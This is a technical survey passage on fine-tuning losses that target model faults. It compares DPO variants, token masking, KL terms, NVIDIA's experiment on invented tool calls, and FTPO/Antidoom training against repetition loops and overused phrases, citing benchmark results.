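
$$\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin}) + \alpha.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's push is 0.05 at the start of training and shrinks as the margin grows, while the SFT push stays at $\alpha$. At the start, a weight of 0.2 makes the SFT push four times as strong as DPO's, and a weight of 0.05 makes them equal. This holds if the code sums the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens in the SFT term. If it averages them instead, a weight of 0.2 gives each token in a 500-token answer a push of only 0.0004, less than a hundredth of DPO's. Published weights are therefore comparable only when the code computes the SFT term the same way.

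DPO-Positive, usually abbreviated to DPOP, acts only when the chosen answer has become less probable than it was under the reference model. Write $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell_c - \ell_r - \lambda \max(0, -\ell_c)\big]\Big).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, ordinary DPO gives the earlier pair with log-ratios of −1 and −6 a loss of 0.474. With $\lambda = 5$, the penalty is 5 and the bracket becomes $-1 + 6 - 5 = 0$, so the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, the same as before training. For the pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3, the penalty is zero and the loss remains 0.474.

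According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the method came from the observation that DPO can lose accuracy on pairs that differ by only a few edits, so it is a natural candidate for closely matched pairs about one fault. While the penalty is active, the bracket equals $6\ell_c - \ell_r$, so raising the chosen answer's log-probability counts six times as much as lowering the rejected one's. The protection is incomplete, though, because if the rejected log-ratio falls from −6 to −11, the loss returns to 0.474 with the chosen log-ratio still at −1.

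Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO to close this gap. In the margin, they replace the model's probability of the rejected answer with a mixture of that probability and the reference model's. An equal mixture never falls below half the reference model's probability, so lowering the rejected answer's probability further soon stops reducing the loss. The table compares the losses for the two example pairs. The SFT row leaves out a constant that depends on the reference model.

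| Loss | Log-ratios 0 and 0 | Log-ratios +2 and −3 | Log-ratios −1 and −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| DPO with summed SFT term, α = 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.074 | 0.674 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.693 |
| Bounded-DPO, equal mixture | 0.693 | 0.570 | 0.709 |

All three changes give a lower loss to the pair whose chosen answer gained probability than to the displaced pair. With the SFT term at this weight, the displaced pair's loss is still slightly lower than at the start, so the term reduces the incentive for displacement but doesn't remove it.

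Cho and colleagues also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 1% of a preference dataset, to exaggerate how each loss behaves. DPO made both the chosen and rejected answers less probable. The SFT term, with a weight of 1, pushed the chosen answers towards certainty and moved the model far from the reference model. When asked to solve $x^2 + 3 = 12$, that model wrote a long string of repeating fractions. The setup is extreme, but it shows that giving the SFT term too much weight can itself cause repetition.

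In more ordinary training, the differences were small and inconsistent. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the SFT term raised the score over DPO by 0.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 0.8 for a 7-billion-parameter one. DPO-Positive raised it by 1.2 points for the smaller model and lowered it by 0.3 for the larger. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Cho and colleagues used only with the smaller model, the SFT term lowered the score by 0.5 points and DPO-Positive raised it by 1.6. Bounded-DPO scored highest in all three comparisons, but they ran each configuration only once. These tests also measure general ability, so they are weak evidence about which loss best removes a particular fault.

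### Correcting for length

DPO sums the log-ratios of all the tokens in an answer, so long answers can change the margin more than short ones. Suppose the chosen answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01. The log-ratios become +4 and +1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.554, even though the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected tokens rose by the same amount. If chosen answers are usually longer, the model can therefore learn to write longer answers.

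SimPO, a variant of DPO, removes this effect by averaging over tokens. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, writes its loss as

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{|y_r|} - \gamma\right]\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ is a target for the gap between the averages. In Sun's comparison on two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, SimPO's answers were about 8% shorter than DPO's. A judge that corrects for length preferred SimPO, with win rates of 44.0% against 41.8% on the first model and 73.1% against 66.9% on the second. Without the correction, DPO had the higher win rate on both.

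SimPO also drops the reference model and adds $\gamma$, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging. A developer who wants to keep the reference model can divide DPO's log-ratios by length instead.

Length corrections can also have side effects. The Ling team found that DPO with length regularization shortened answers, but ordinary DPO did better overall, particularly on mathematics and coding. *Every FLOP Counts* suggests that the correction weakened training on the long solutions that hard problems need. Averaging over tokens is also poorly suited to fixing loops because, as in GRPO, it weakens the training signal on each token of a long looped answer.

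### Masking tokens

Masking leaves selected tokens out of the preference comparison. If $\ell_{c,t}$ and $\ell_{r,t}$ are the log-ratios of individual tokens, the margin becomes

$$\beta\left[\sum_t m_{c,t}\,\ell_{c,t} - \sum_t m_{r,t}\,\ell_{r,t}\right],$$

where each $m$ is 1 for a token that counts and 0 for a masked one. The model still reads the masked tokens as context for those that follow.

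Meta used masking to correct a fault that DPO itself seemed to cause. Chat models use special tokens to mark who is speaking and where an answer ends, and these appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, including them in the loss could make the model repeat text at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Meta hypothesizes that this happens because DPO tries to make the same token both more and less probable. Masking these tokens in both answers removes the direct conflict. The TeleChat2 recipe masks the end markers for the same reason.

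The Ling team used a much broader mask to correct badly formatted answers. After the main DPO training, it ran an extra DPO stage on pairs with identical reasoning and different formatting, and masked everything except the formatting so that the loss did not penalize good reasoning in the rejected answers. Scores rose on all seven benchmarks, which were scored with formatting requirements taken into account. They rose from 57.1% to 63.7% on questions from China's college entrance exam and from 80.2% to 80.6% on the MATH set. The main DPO training had lowered scores on two of the seven, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math, and the formatting stage raised both above their original SFT levels. The results support the stage as a whole, but they do not show how much of the gain came from the mask and how much from the new pairs.

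Another option is to mask common words throughout a general preference dataset. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* that 69 kinds of token made up 55.1% of all the answer text in one such dataset. They masked every kind that made up more than 0.2% of the text in a sample of 4,000 pairs. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, from 49.7% to 52.8%.

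The masked tokens carried little information about which answer people preferred. When Saini and colleagues gave a reward model only the frequent tokens, its rankings agreed with human labels 51.7% of the time, close to chance. Without the frequent tokens, agreement was 61.4%, compared with 67.8% for complete answers. However, their mask includes asterisks, backticks and line breaks, which a developer trying to correct formatting would need to keep in the comparison.

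Masking every token that the two answers share can make the model worse. *TD-DPO* (2026), which targets flattery in dialogues about autism therapy, tried this on both answers in each pair. The score on its sycophancy benchmark fell from 92.31 to 87.91, and the model's answers became longer and more repetitive. *TD-DPO* attributes this to the loss of context that shared tokens provide and that learning requires. This result favors masking only tokens with a known problem over masking all shared tokens.

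### Adding a KL term

DPO already contains a reference model, but its loss does not register where any displaced probability goes. An explicit KL term can do so by comparing the full distribution over the next token at each position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. In the earlier example, training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" from 0.1 to 0.47. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's loss falls by about 0.049 in the process. The KL divergence is about 0.46, so a KL term with a coefficient of 0.05 adds 0.023 to the loss and cancels almost half of that improvement. The change to "Yes" now has a cost, although the word appears in neither answer.

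A developer can compute the term on the stored answers or on unrelated text on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. TDPO, another DPO variant, uses a forward KL term, which averages over the reference model's probabilities instead of the current model's. In the comparison by Saini and colleagues, TDPO's scores on the 7-billion-parameter model were within the reported uncertainty of DPO's on three of the four general measures. Its win rate on the fourth, a chat test called Arena-Hard, was slightly higher, at 53.0% against 52.1%. These measures might not show a reduction in side effects.

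### Penalizing another answer directly

The loss can also penalize a third answer outside the preference pair. Sun penalizes the answer that the reference model produces by always picking the most probable next token. The penalty applies only while the current model assigns the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. Sun calls this method DPOP, an abbreviation also used for DPO-Positive, which is unrelated.

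The best version penalized the answer's average log-probability. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the length-controlled win rate from DPO's 41.8% to 46.4%, but also made answers about 8% longer. A token-level unlikelihood penalty, similar to the one Welleck and colleagues used against repetition, gave 41.4%, slightly worse than DPO alone.

Sun's method penalizes the reference model's answer whether or not that answer is bad. To target a specific fault, a developer could restrict the penalty to answers that a detector has flagged, but Sun did not test this.

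### NVIDIA's experiment on invented tool calls

NVIDIA combined several of these pieces in an experiment on the Nemotron 3 Nano model after SFT. Its researchers took 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 multiple-choice questions in science and technology, and had the model write 32 solutions to each. From these 64,000 solutions they built about 50,000 preference samples in three categories:

| Category | Tools declared | What decides the label |
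|---|---|---|
| No tools | No | Whether the final answer is correct |
| With tools | Yes | Whether the final answer is correct |
| Hallucination penalty | No | Any invented tool call makes an answer rejected |

Only the last category targets the fault directly. The other two teach the model to solve problems with and without tools. As NVIDIA describes the labels, a correct answer in the first category could be the chosen response even if it contains an invented tool call.

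The loss had three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}.$$

The SFT term was meant to stabilize the outputs, and the KL term to keep the model from moving too far from its starting point. NVIDIA gives the KL coefficient but not the term's formula. Training lasted only 50 steps, with 128 samples per step and a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, so it used 6,400 samples, about an eighth of the dataset. This is consistent with NVIDIA's report of similar benefits from datasets of 10,000 samples or fewer.

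The researchers then tested the model without tools on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

| Test | Invented calls before | Invented calls after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 1.25% | 0% | 80.88% | 84.58% |
| GPQA | 8.33% | 0.7% | 65.15% | 69.19% |

On GPQA, the stage removed more than 90% of the invented calls, and accuracy rose by 4.0 points. This is good evidence that a short DPO stage can sharply reduce a fault that a program can detect, at least on problems like those in training. The training and test problems are all mathematics and science questions, so the results do not measure how often the model would invent calls in ordinary conversation or coding.

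Removing invented calls can explain at most 1.25 points of the 3.7-point accuracy gain on AIME25, because only 1.25% of answers contained one before training. The rest must have come from something else, such as the correctness labels, the SFT term or chance variation between test runs. On GPQA, the drop in invented calls is large enough to account for the whole gain, but the correctness labels could have contributed too. NVIDIA does not report runs that leave out one category or one term, so readers cannot attribute the gains to any single part of the recipe.

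Other work suggests that correcting how a model uses tools does not necessarily improve its final answers much. *From Proof to Program* (2025) used DPO to correct poor reasoning in models that rely on tools. The trained model's win rate, a measure of its reasoning, rose from 45.6% to 58.2%, but its final-answer accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, to 27.6%.

NVIDIA left this DPO stage out of the released model because reinforcement learning had already achieved comparable performance. The experiment therefore shows that DPO is a low-compute alternative to reinforcement learning for fixing this fault, but not whether DPO would help further after a successful reinforcement learning run.

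### The effect on legitimate tool calls

NVIDIA's results also don't show whether the training made the model reluctant to call tools, which is the most obvious possible side effect. They cover only tests without tools, where a reluctant model would score well because it would invent few calls. Yin and colleagues tested for this side effect and found that it was substantial.

The starting model was ReCall-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with GRPO to reason before calling tools. That training had raised the model's reward on tool-using tasks from 0.22 to 0.45, but it had also raised the rate at which the model invented calls when no tools were available, from 34.8% to 90.2%. Training the model to call tools without reasoning first raised that rate only to 41.4%, so most of the increase was associated with the reasoning.

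An instruction not to use undeclared tools reduced the rate of invented calls only from 90.2% to 87.5%. DPO, using the pairs in both directions described earlier, reduced it to 55.8%, and the failure rate with an irrelevant tool fell from 100% to 71.4%. But the reward on legitimate tool-using tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34, a loss of almost half the gain from GRPO, and the model still invented calls more often than it had before GRPO.

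Adding examples of correct tool use was therefore not enough to protect that skill. The two experiments differ in their models, data and starting fault rates, so comparing them does not show whether NVIDIA's SFT and KL terms would have prevented the decline. ReCall-7B began with a fault in nine out of ten answers, and correcting it required a much larger change than NVIDIA needed. To find out whether a similar fix has made a model too cautious, a developer needs to run the same tool-using tasks before and after the DPO stage, with the right tools available.

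## Changing single tokens to stop loops and stock phrases

A program can often find the single token where a loop or overused phrase starts, so training doesn't have to target the whole answer. Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) trains the model at that position and is designed to change as little else as possible. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) introduced FTPO to remove stock phrases from fiction, and Liquid AI later adapted it to stop endless repetition.

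### How a loop forms

A loop tends to begin when a model is unsure how to continue. According to Liquid AI, training makes some tokens likely in almost any context, including "Wait" and "Alternatively" in reasoning models. When no useful next step stands out, the model picks one of these tokens and starts the same piece of reasoning again. In about 20,000 loops from the early LFM2.5-2.6B model, the most common opening tokens were "the" (11.4%), "So" (4.5%), "Alternatively" (3.2%), "Wait" (2.6%) and "But" (2.5%). These five opened only about a quarter of the loops, so banning them would leave most loops in place, and it would also badly damage the model's prose.

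When a model is caught in a loop, each repetition makes the next one more likely, until every token in the repeated passage has a probability close to 1. According to *Circular Reasoning*, the model gets stuck on an idea before it starts to repeat the same words.

Low temperatures make loops harder to escape, and greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, removes the chance that random sampling will break the loop. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined failed solutions to AIME 2025 problems. With greedy decoding, 83% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's failures contained a loop, compared with 48% with random sampling. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 52% and 38%. These counts include repeated returns to reasoning the model had already found to be wrong, even if the wording changed.

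A model can also get stuck in a loop when it samples randomly. In top-p sampling, the model draws only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) shows that if the token that continues the loop reaches the threshold by itself, the model has no other token to choose, so the loop is locked at that position. With a threshold of 0.95, for example, a token with a probability of 0.96 is certain to come next. Even loops that aren't locked can last a long time. If each repetition has a 1% chance of ending the loop, about 37% of loops survive 100 repetitions, and if the chance is 0.1%, about 90% do.

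How often a model loops also depends on the kind of output. With default settings, Qwen3-4B looped on none of the prose prompts in that study but on 21% of the prompts for structured output, so a developer who tests only essays could miss the problem. Llama-3.1-8B looped on 7% of the prose prompts and 16% of the structured ones.

### Why phrases become overused

An overused phrase is harder to notice, because each use may read well enough. The fault appears only when one compares many outputs. Paech and colleagues had each model write 2,000 pieces of fiction and calculated

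$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)},$$

the frequency of a pattern $p$ in the model's writing divided by its frequency in human writing. In Gemma-3-12B's stories, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent as in human text. The word sequence "heart hammered ribs", counted after removing common words such as "against", was 1,192 times as frequent. The largest ratios partly reflect how rare a name is in human text, so they are better for finding suspicious patterns than for ranking how much they annoy readers.

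The causes of this overuse are less clear. Liquid AI suggests that models trained on synthetic data learn to overuse the same words as the models that generated it. Paech and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences reduces the variety of a model's outputs. They also found that "flickered" was among the most overused words for 98.5% of 67 models, and that models in the same family had more similar lists of overused words than models from different families. Either shared training data or similar training methods would explain both findings.

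### Finding the token to change

Paech and colleagues began with the Antislop Sampler, which suppresses unwanted phrases during generation. After a whole unwanted phrase has appeared, the sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, multiplies that token's probability by $10^{-10s}$, and samples again. The setting $s$ runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which is effectively a ban. Acting only on whole phrases avoids a problem with banning individual tokens. If the tokenizer splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token.

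Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, "tapestry" is on the list and $s = 0.2$. The probability of "Tapestry" falls from 0.99 to 0.0099. The next candidate, "Mural", has a probability of 0.0005, about 5% of 0.0099. The sampler requires a candidate to have at least 10% of the top token's probability, so it excludes "Mural" and keeps "Tapestry". At $s = 0.4$, the sampler removed about 90% of listed phrases from ordinary stories but still allowed them when a prompt asked for them.

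At full strength, the sampler removed all listed patterns without lowering writing quality. But going back and sampling again cut generation speed by 69% with a list of 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Training the model avoids this slowdown, and the sampler supplies the training data. Each time it goes back, it records the text so far, the token that started the unwanted phrase, and the plausible alternatives at that position.

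### The FTPO loss

Suppose a model has written "Once upon a time, Princess" and is about to add "Elara". The rejected token $r$ is "Elara", and the set $C$ of chosen tokens contains alternatives such as "Nadia" and "Freya". Write $y[j]$ for the logit of token $j$. The gap between a chosen token and the rejected one is

$$\Delta_c = y[c] - y[r],$$

and $e^{\Delta_c}$ is the ratio of their probabilities. At a gap of −3, the model is about 20 times as likely to write the rejected token.

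DPO can train on the same tokens. Both answers are a single token after the same text, so the softmax denominators cancel and DPO's margin becomes $\beta(\Delta_c - \Delta_c^{\text{ref}})$, where $\Delta_c^{\text{ref}}$ is the gap in the reference model. The loss therefore depends on how far the gap has moved from its reference value, regardless of whether the chosen token now scores higher than the rejected one. If the gap starts at −3 and reaches +2, DPO's gradient on the gap with $\beta = 0.1$ is still about three quarters of its initial size.

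FTPO sets a target $m$ for the gap itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_{c \in C} w_c \ln\big(1 + e^{\,m - \Delta_c}\big)}{\sum_{c \in C} w_c}, \qquad w_c = \operatorname{clamp}\!\left(\frac{m - \Delta_c}{m},\, 0,\, 1\right).$$

The logarithm is roughly equal to the shortfall $m - \Delta_c$ when the shortfall is large. The weight $w_c$ is 1 while a chosen token scores below the rejected one. It shrinks as the chosen token's score rises above the rejected one's, and reaches 0 when the gap $\Delta_c$ reaches $m$.

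Take $m = 2$, the default in Paech and colleagues' code, with gaps of −1 for "Nadia" and −3 for "Freya". Training then raises both gaps by 2:

| Token | Gap | Shortfall | Penalty | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, before | −1 | 3 | 3.05 | 1 |
| Freya, before | −3 | 5 | 5.01 | 1 |
| Nadia, after | 1 | 1 | 1.31 | 0.5 |
| Freya, after | −1 | 3 | 3.05 | 1 |

The loss falls from $(3.05 + 5.01)/2 \approx 4.03$ to $(0.5 \times 1.31 + 3.05)/1.5 \approx 2.47$. If the code treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient, the push on Nadia's gap falls from about 0.48 to 0.24, while the push on Freya's rises from 0.50 to 0.64. The push stops when both gaps reach 2. Each alternative is then about 7.4 times as probable as "Elara", so the model can still use the name.

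Because the formula divides by the sum of the weights, the weights mainly shift the push from tokens that are ahead to tokens that are behind. With a single chosen token, the weight cancels out, so the push continues until the gap reaches $m$ and then stops abruptly.

The preference loss alone would let the model satisfy the gaps by moving all its logits in damaging ways. FTPO therefore ties them to the reference model with two more terms. With $d_j = y[j] - y_{\text{ref}}[j]$ for the change in a logit, $T$ for the chosen and rejected tokens, and $N$ for the rest of the vocabulary,

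$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max\big(|d_j| - \tau,\, 0\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rest}} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} d_j^2,$$

and the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FTPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_{\text{target}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \lambda_{\text{rest}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{rest}}.$$

The chosen and rejected logits can move by up to $\tau$ without penalty, and any movement beyond that is penalized only lightly. The published settings for Gemma are $\tau = 0.5$, $\lambda_{\text{target}} = 0.05$ and $\lambda_{\text{rest}} = 0.4$. Suppose the gaps above rose by 2 because Elara's logit fell by 1.5 and the other two each rose by 0.5. Only Elara's logit moved by more than $\tau$, exceeding it by 1, so the loose tether adds $0.05 \times 1/3 \approx 0.017$ to the loss. If all the logits outside these three also moved by 1.5, the tight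 tether would add 0.9.

However, the tight tether averages over the whole vocabulary. If one logit out of 240,000 moved by 1.5, the tether would add less than 0.000004 to the loss. It therefore resists a general drift much more strongly than it resists a large change in one unrelated token.

Both tethers compare logits because a token's probability can change even when its logit does not. With the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0, lowering the first logit to 0 raises the third token's probability from 9% to 21%. A KL penalty would push the third logit down to compensate, whereas a tether on logits would not move it. FTPO also gives more control than unlikelihood training over where the lost probability goes, because it uses a set of chosen tokens.

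### FTPO against DPO on stock phrases

Paech and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B with FTPO and DPO on the same token pairs, using lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. They also trained Mistral-Small-3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B with FTPO on 1,000 patterns. MMLU tests general knowledge. GPT-5 scored writing quality, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 scored stories of about 30,000 tokens. The diversity score combines several measures of varied vocabulary, with the original model's score set to 100. The last column gives the reduction in listed patterns.

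| Model and training | MMLU | GSM8K | Long stories | Writing quality | Diversity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 0.590 | 0.888 | 51.3 | 67.80 | 100.00 | 0% |
| Gemma, FTPO, 2,000 | 0.559 | 0.876 | 47.5 | 68.93 | 101.05 | 92.39% |
| Gemma, FTPO, 4,000 | 0.565 | 0.880 | 49.4 | 67.31 | 97.68 | 90.15% |
| Gemma, FTPO, 8,000 | 0.592 | 0.889 | 52.3 | 67.49 | 95.09 | 83.40% |
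| Gemma, DPO, 2,000 | 0.541 | 0.847 | 36.6 | 62.98 | 91.03 | 82.00% |
| Gemma, DPO, 4,000 | 0.549 | 0.861 | 34.8 | 58.24 | 81.92 | 80.64% |
| Gemma, DPO, 8,000 | 0.571 | 0.864 | 26.9 | 54.61 | 73.92 | 81.44% |
| Mistral, original | 0.812 | 0.900 | 56.03 | 72.93 | 100.00 | 0% |
| Mistral, FTPO, 1,000 | 0.811 | 0.895 | 58.38 | 74.60 | 102.10 | 89.46% |
| Llama, original | 0.801 | 0.929 | 36.77 | 64.34 | 100.00 | 0% |
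| Llama, FTPO, 1,000 | 0.799 | 0.923 | 35.57 | 63.16 | 99.66 | 66.41% |

FTPO beat DPO on every measure and with every list. The difference was largest on long stories, where training with DPO on the longest list nearly halved the score. FTPO's advantage in suppression shrank from 10 points with 2,000 patterns to 2 points with 8,000.

FTPO still had side effects. With the 2,000-pattern list, Gemma's MMLU score fell from 0.590 to 0.559 and its score on long stories fell from 51.3 to 47.5. Llama was prone to repetition and other damage during training, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer. That protected most of its scores but removed just 66% of the listed patterns. The abstract of *Antislop* at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, repeats the 2025 preprint's claim of a 90% reduction with performance maintained or improved. The results for Mistral nearly support this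 claim, but Llama's results and Gemma's MMLU scores with the two shorter lists do not.

The DPO comparison covers only Gemma, and the main runs used $\beta = 0.1$. In another test with 1,000 patterns, raising $\beta$ to 1 cut DPO's quality loss to less than 1%, but DPO then reduced the listed patterns by 74.7%, compared with 94.4% for FTPO. Language models did all the quality scoring, and Paech and colleagues recommend repeating it with human raters.

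### Which parts of the loss protect the model

Paech and colleagues also changed the margin and the loose tether one at a time on Gemma. They trained on up to 10,000 samples and stopped early if the model preferred the chosen tokens in 95% of cases.

| Setting | Writing quality | Reduction | Samples used | Change in chosen logits | Change in rejected logits | Change in other logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
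| Original model | 67.80 | 0% | – | – | – | – |
| Default | 67.89 | 84.51% | 66% | +1.23 | −3.93 | −0.26 |
| Margin of 16 instead of 2 | 19.57 | 98.24% | 37% | +1.48 | −7.02 | −0.35 |
| No loose tether | 39.65 | 94.54% | 46% | −2.91 | −8.31 | −3.17 |
| Loose tether eight times as strong | 69.68 | 55.86% | 100% | +1.18 | −1.50 | +0.07 |

A margin of 16 practically disables the automatic stop. With that setting, the rejected logits fell much further and the model's writing collapsed into repetitions of single words. Lowering these logits too far can therefore cause far worse repetition than the method was meant to remove.

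Removing the loose tether also badly reduced the model's writing quality. The paper's text puts the loss at 71%, but the scores in its table give 41.5%. The 71% figure matches the run with a margin of 16. By either figure, both protections mattered a lot, and the automatic stop mattered more.

Strengthening the tether preserved quality but left nearly half the unwanted patterns. By the end, the model preferred the chosen tokens in only 74% of cases. The experiment did not remove the tight tether or reduce the set of chosen tokens to one, so it gives no evidence about how much the tight tether or the use of multiple chosen tokens contributes.

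### Antidoom and the start of a loop

Liquid AI calls its version of the method Antidoom. It generates answers at low temperature to prompts that tend to cause loops, then searches the answers for a passage that repeats at least four times over at least 60 characters. The rejected token is the first token of the first repeat. For example, if a model writes "Wait, let me check the sum again" five times in a row, the first check may be sensible, and the rejected token is the "Wait" that starts the second.

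At that position, the program collects the model's other likely tokens, discards very short ones and ones without letters or digits, and keeps up to 20 as chosen tokens. It then reduces the share of the most common tokens in the training data, because "Wait", "So" and "the" would otherwise dominate, and suppressing them too much makes the model reason worse.

Liquid AI usually trains for one pass over the data with LoRA, at ranks of 128 to 256, where the rank sets the size of the matrices LoRA adds. For the early LFM2.5-2.6B model, generating 20,000 training pairs took about an hour on eight GPUs, and training took one to two hours on one GPU. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the published code extends the DPO trainer in a widely used open-source library, so a developer who already trains with DPO doesn't need an entirely new system.

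Liquid AI reports that looping fell from 10.2% to 1.4% on LFM2.5-2.6B and, with greedy decoding, from 22.9% to 1% on Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from another developer. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) independently confirms that Qwen3.5-4B is prone to looping. In one of its test settings, the model produced unusually long and repetitive reasoning, and reading the outputs showed that many were loops.

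Liquid AI also reports higher benchmark scores for both models and attributes the gains entirely to the reduction in looping. This explanation is plausible because the training data consist of single tokens and contain no new mathematics. The effect of temperature also supports it. Before training, the LFM model looped less and scored higher as temperature rose. Afterwards, it did best near temperature 0 and worse at 1, which suggests that high temperatures had helped mainly by breaking loops. But the company did not separately measure answers that would have finished without looping, so other effects may have contributed.

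Training for too long undoes the benefit, often by creating new loops. Liquid AI stops when the chosen tokens beat the rejected one in 35% of samples, which typically reduced looping from 20–30% to 1–2%. Antislop's main runs used a threshold of 85% for stock phrases, so a setting that works for one fault can be much too high for another.

Even a successful run can expose new loops, because the probability taken from one token goes to other tokens that may start loops of their own. Liquid AI therefore sometimes repeats the process, collecting loops from the newly trained model and training on those, which keeps the data on-policy.

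### Independent runs with mixed results

The Antidoom results come from its developer. *Jais 3* applies the procedure to six models of 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, with identical loss and optimizer settings. Only the number of pairs, the maximum text length and, in some models, the placement of the LoRA matrices differed. The procedure is therefore practical well beyond small models, though adoption alone is weak evidence of how well it works.

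In *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora*, Hugging Face user jiguack tested this more directly by training Qwen3.5-9B on 5,361 FTPO pairs. The first published evaluation used 100 mathematics problems, 70 of which had also supplied training data. The results below come from a new evaluation on 153 problems that had not supplied training data, with answers limited to about 8,000 tokens. The repetition penalty lowers the logits of recently used tokens during generation.

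| Setup | Correct answers | Looping answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.6% | 48.4% |
| Untrained with repetition penalty | 63.4% | 12.4% |
| FTPO | 68.0% | 26.8% |
| FTPO with repetition penalty | 69.9% | 7.2% |

The penalty removed more loops, but FTPO turned more loops into correct answers. FTPO fixed 26 problems and broke 5, while the penalty fixed 21 and broke 10. The FTPO runs also compressed the model's working memory, but the untrained model looped at the same rate with compression and was slightly less accurate.

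With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, training in three stages raised accuracy from 72.5% to 86.9%, reduced looping from 57.5% to 34.0%, and nearly halved the average answer length. The trained model stopped looping on 46 problems but started looping on 10 others. Accuracy doesn't capture the full benefit, because on 18 problems the untrained model found the right answer and then kept rechecking it until it reached the limit.

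These results point in the same direction as Liquid AI's, but the effect was smaller, and a third of the answers still looped in the longer runs. The models, prompts and definitions of a loop differ, and jiguack's training data included long cycles in which the model repeatedly checks its own work. Two runs with identical settings scored 66 and 72 on a 100-problem test, so small differences between FTPO variants are weak evidence that one is better.

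A less favourable result comes from another individual developer, Quazim0t0, in *Anti-DEGR ToolKit*, who applied FTPO to a model with only 86 million parameters. Weakening the tether removed more loops but damaged the model's predictions and its ability to reuse relevant earlier text:

| Tether weight | Looping answers | Reuse of context | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64% | 0.076 | – |
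| 3.0 | 52% | 0.075 | −0.1% |
| 1.0 | 24% | 0.010 | +5.8% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 0.000 | +15.4% |

Copying an earlier phrase is sometimes right, for example when a story returns to a character's name. A loss that only ever punishes repetition can suppress this too. Quazim0t0 therefore added examples in which repeating an earlier token was correct, with a term that penalizes the model if that token does not lead all others by a margin:

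$$\lambda_g \ln\!\Big(1 + e^{\,m - (y[g] - \max_{k \neq g} y[k])}\Big),$$

where $g$ is the token that should follow. Looping fell to 20%, the reuse score stayed at 0.074, and perplexity rose by 4.1%. On a second small model, however, plain FTPO with a tether weight of 3.0 did better on every measure. The looping figures come from only 90 generated texts per setting, and larger models may separate good repetition from bad more easily. Still, the experiment identifies a side effect that mathematics scores may not detect.

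The measured rate also depended on the detector here. Quazim0t0's program detected only exact cycles, so it missed a model that wrote that carrots could substitute for regular carrots and then repeated the sentence with potatoes.

### Repetition penalties during generation

For Quazim0t0's small model, a decoding method that compared several candidate continuations and penalized repetition removed every detected loop without any training. Liquid AI regards repetition penalties as a temporary fix that can lower performance. They do have a precise weakness, which *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* derives. If a loop token has probability $q$ and the top-p threshold is $\pi$, subtracting a penalty $d$ from its logit leaves the loop locked whenever

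$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - d \;\geq\; \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

With $\pi = 0.95$, breaking a lock takes a penalty of about 4.0 at $q = 0.999$ and about 6.3 at $q = 0.9999$. A fixed penalty can therefore break some loops and have no effect on others.

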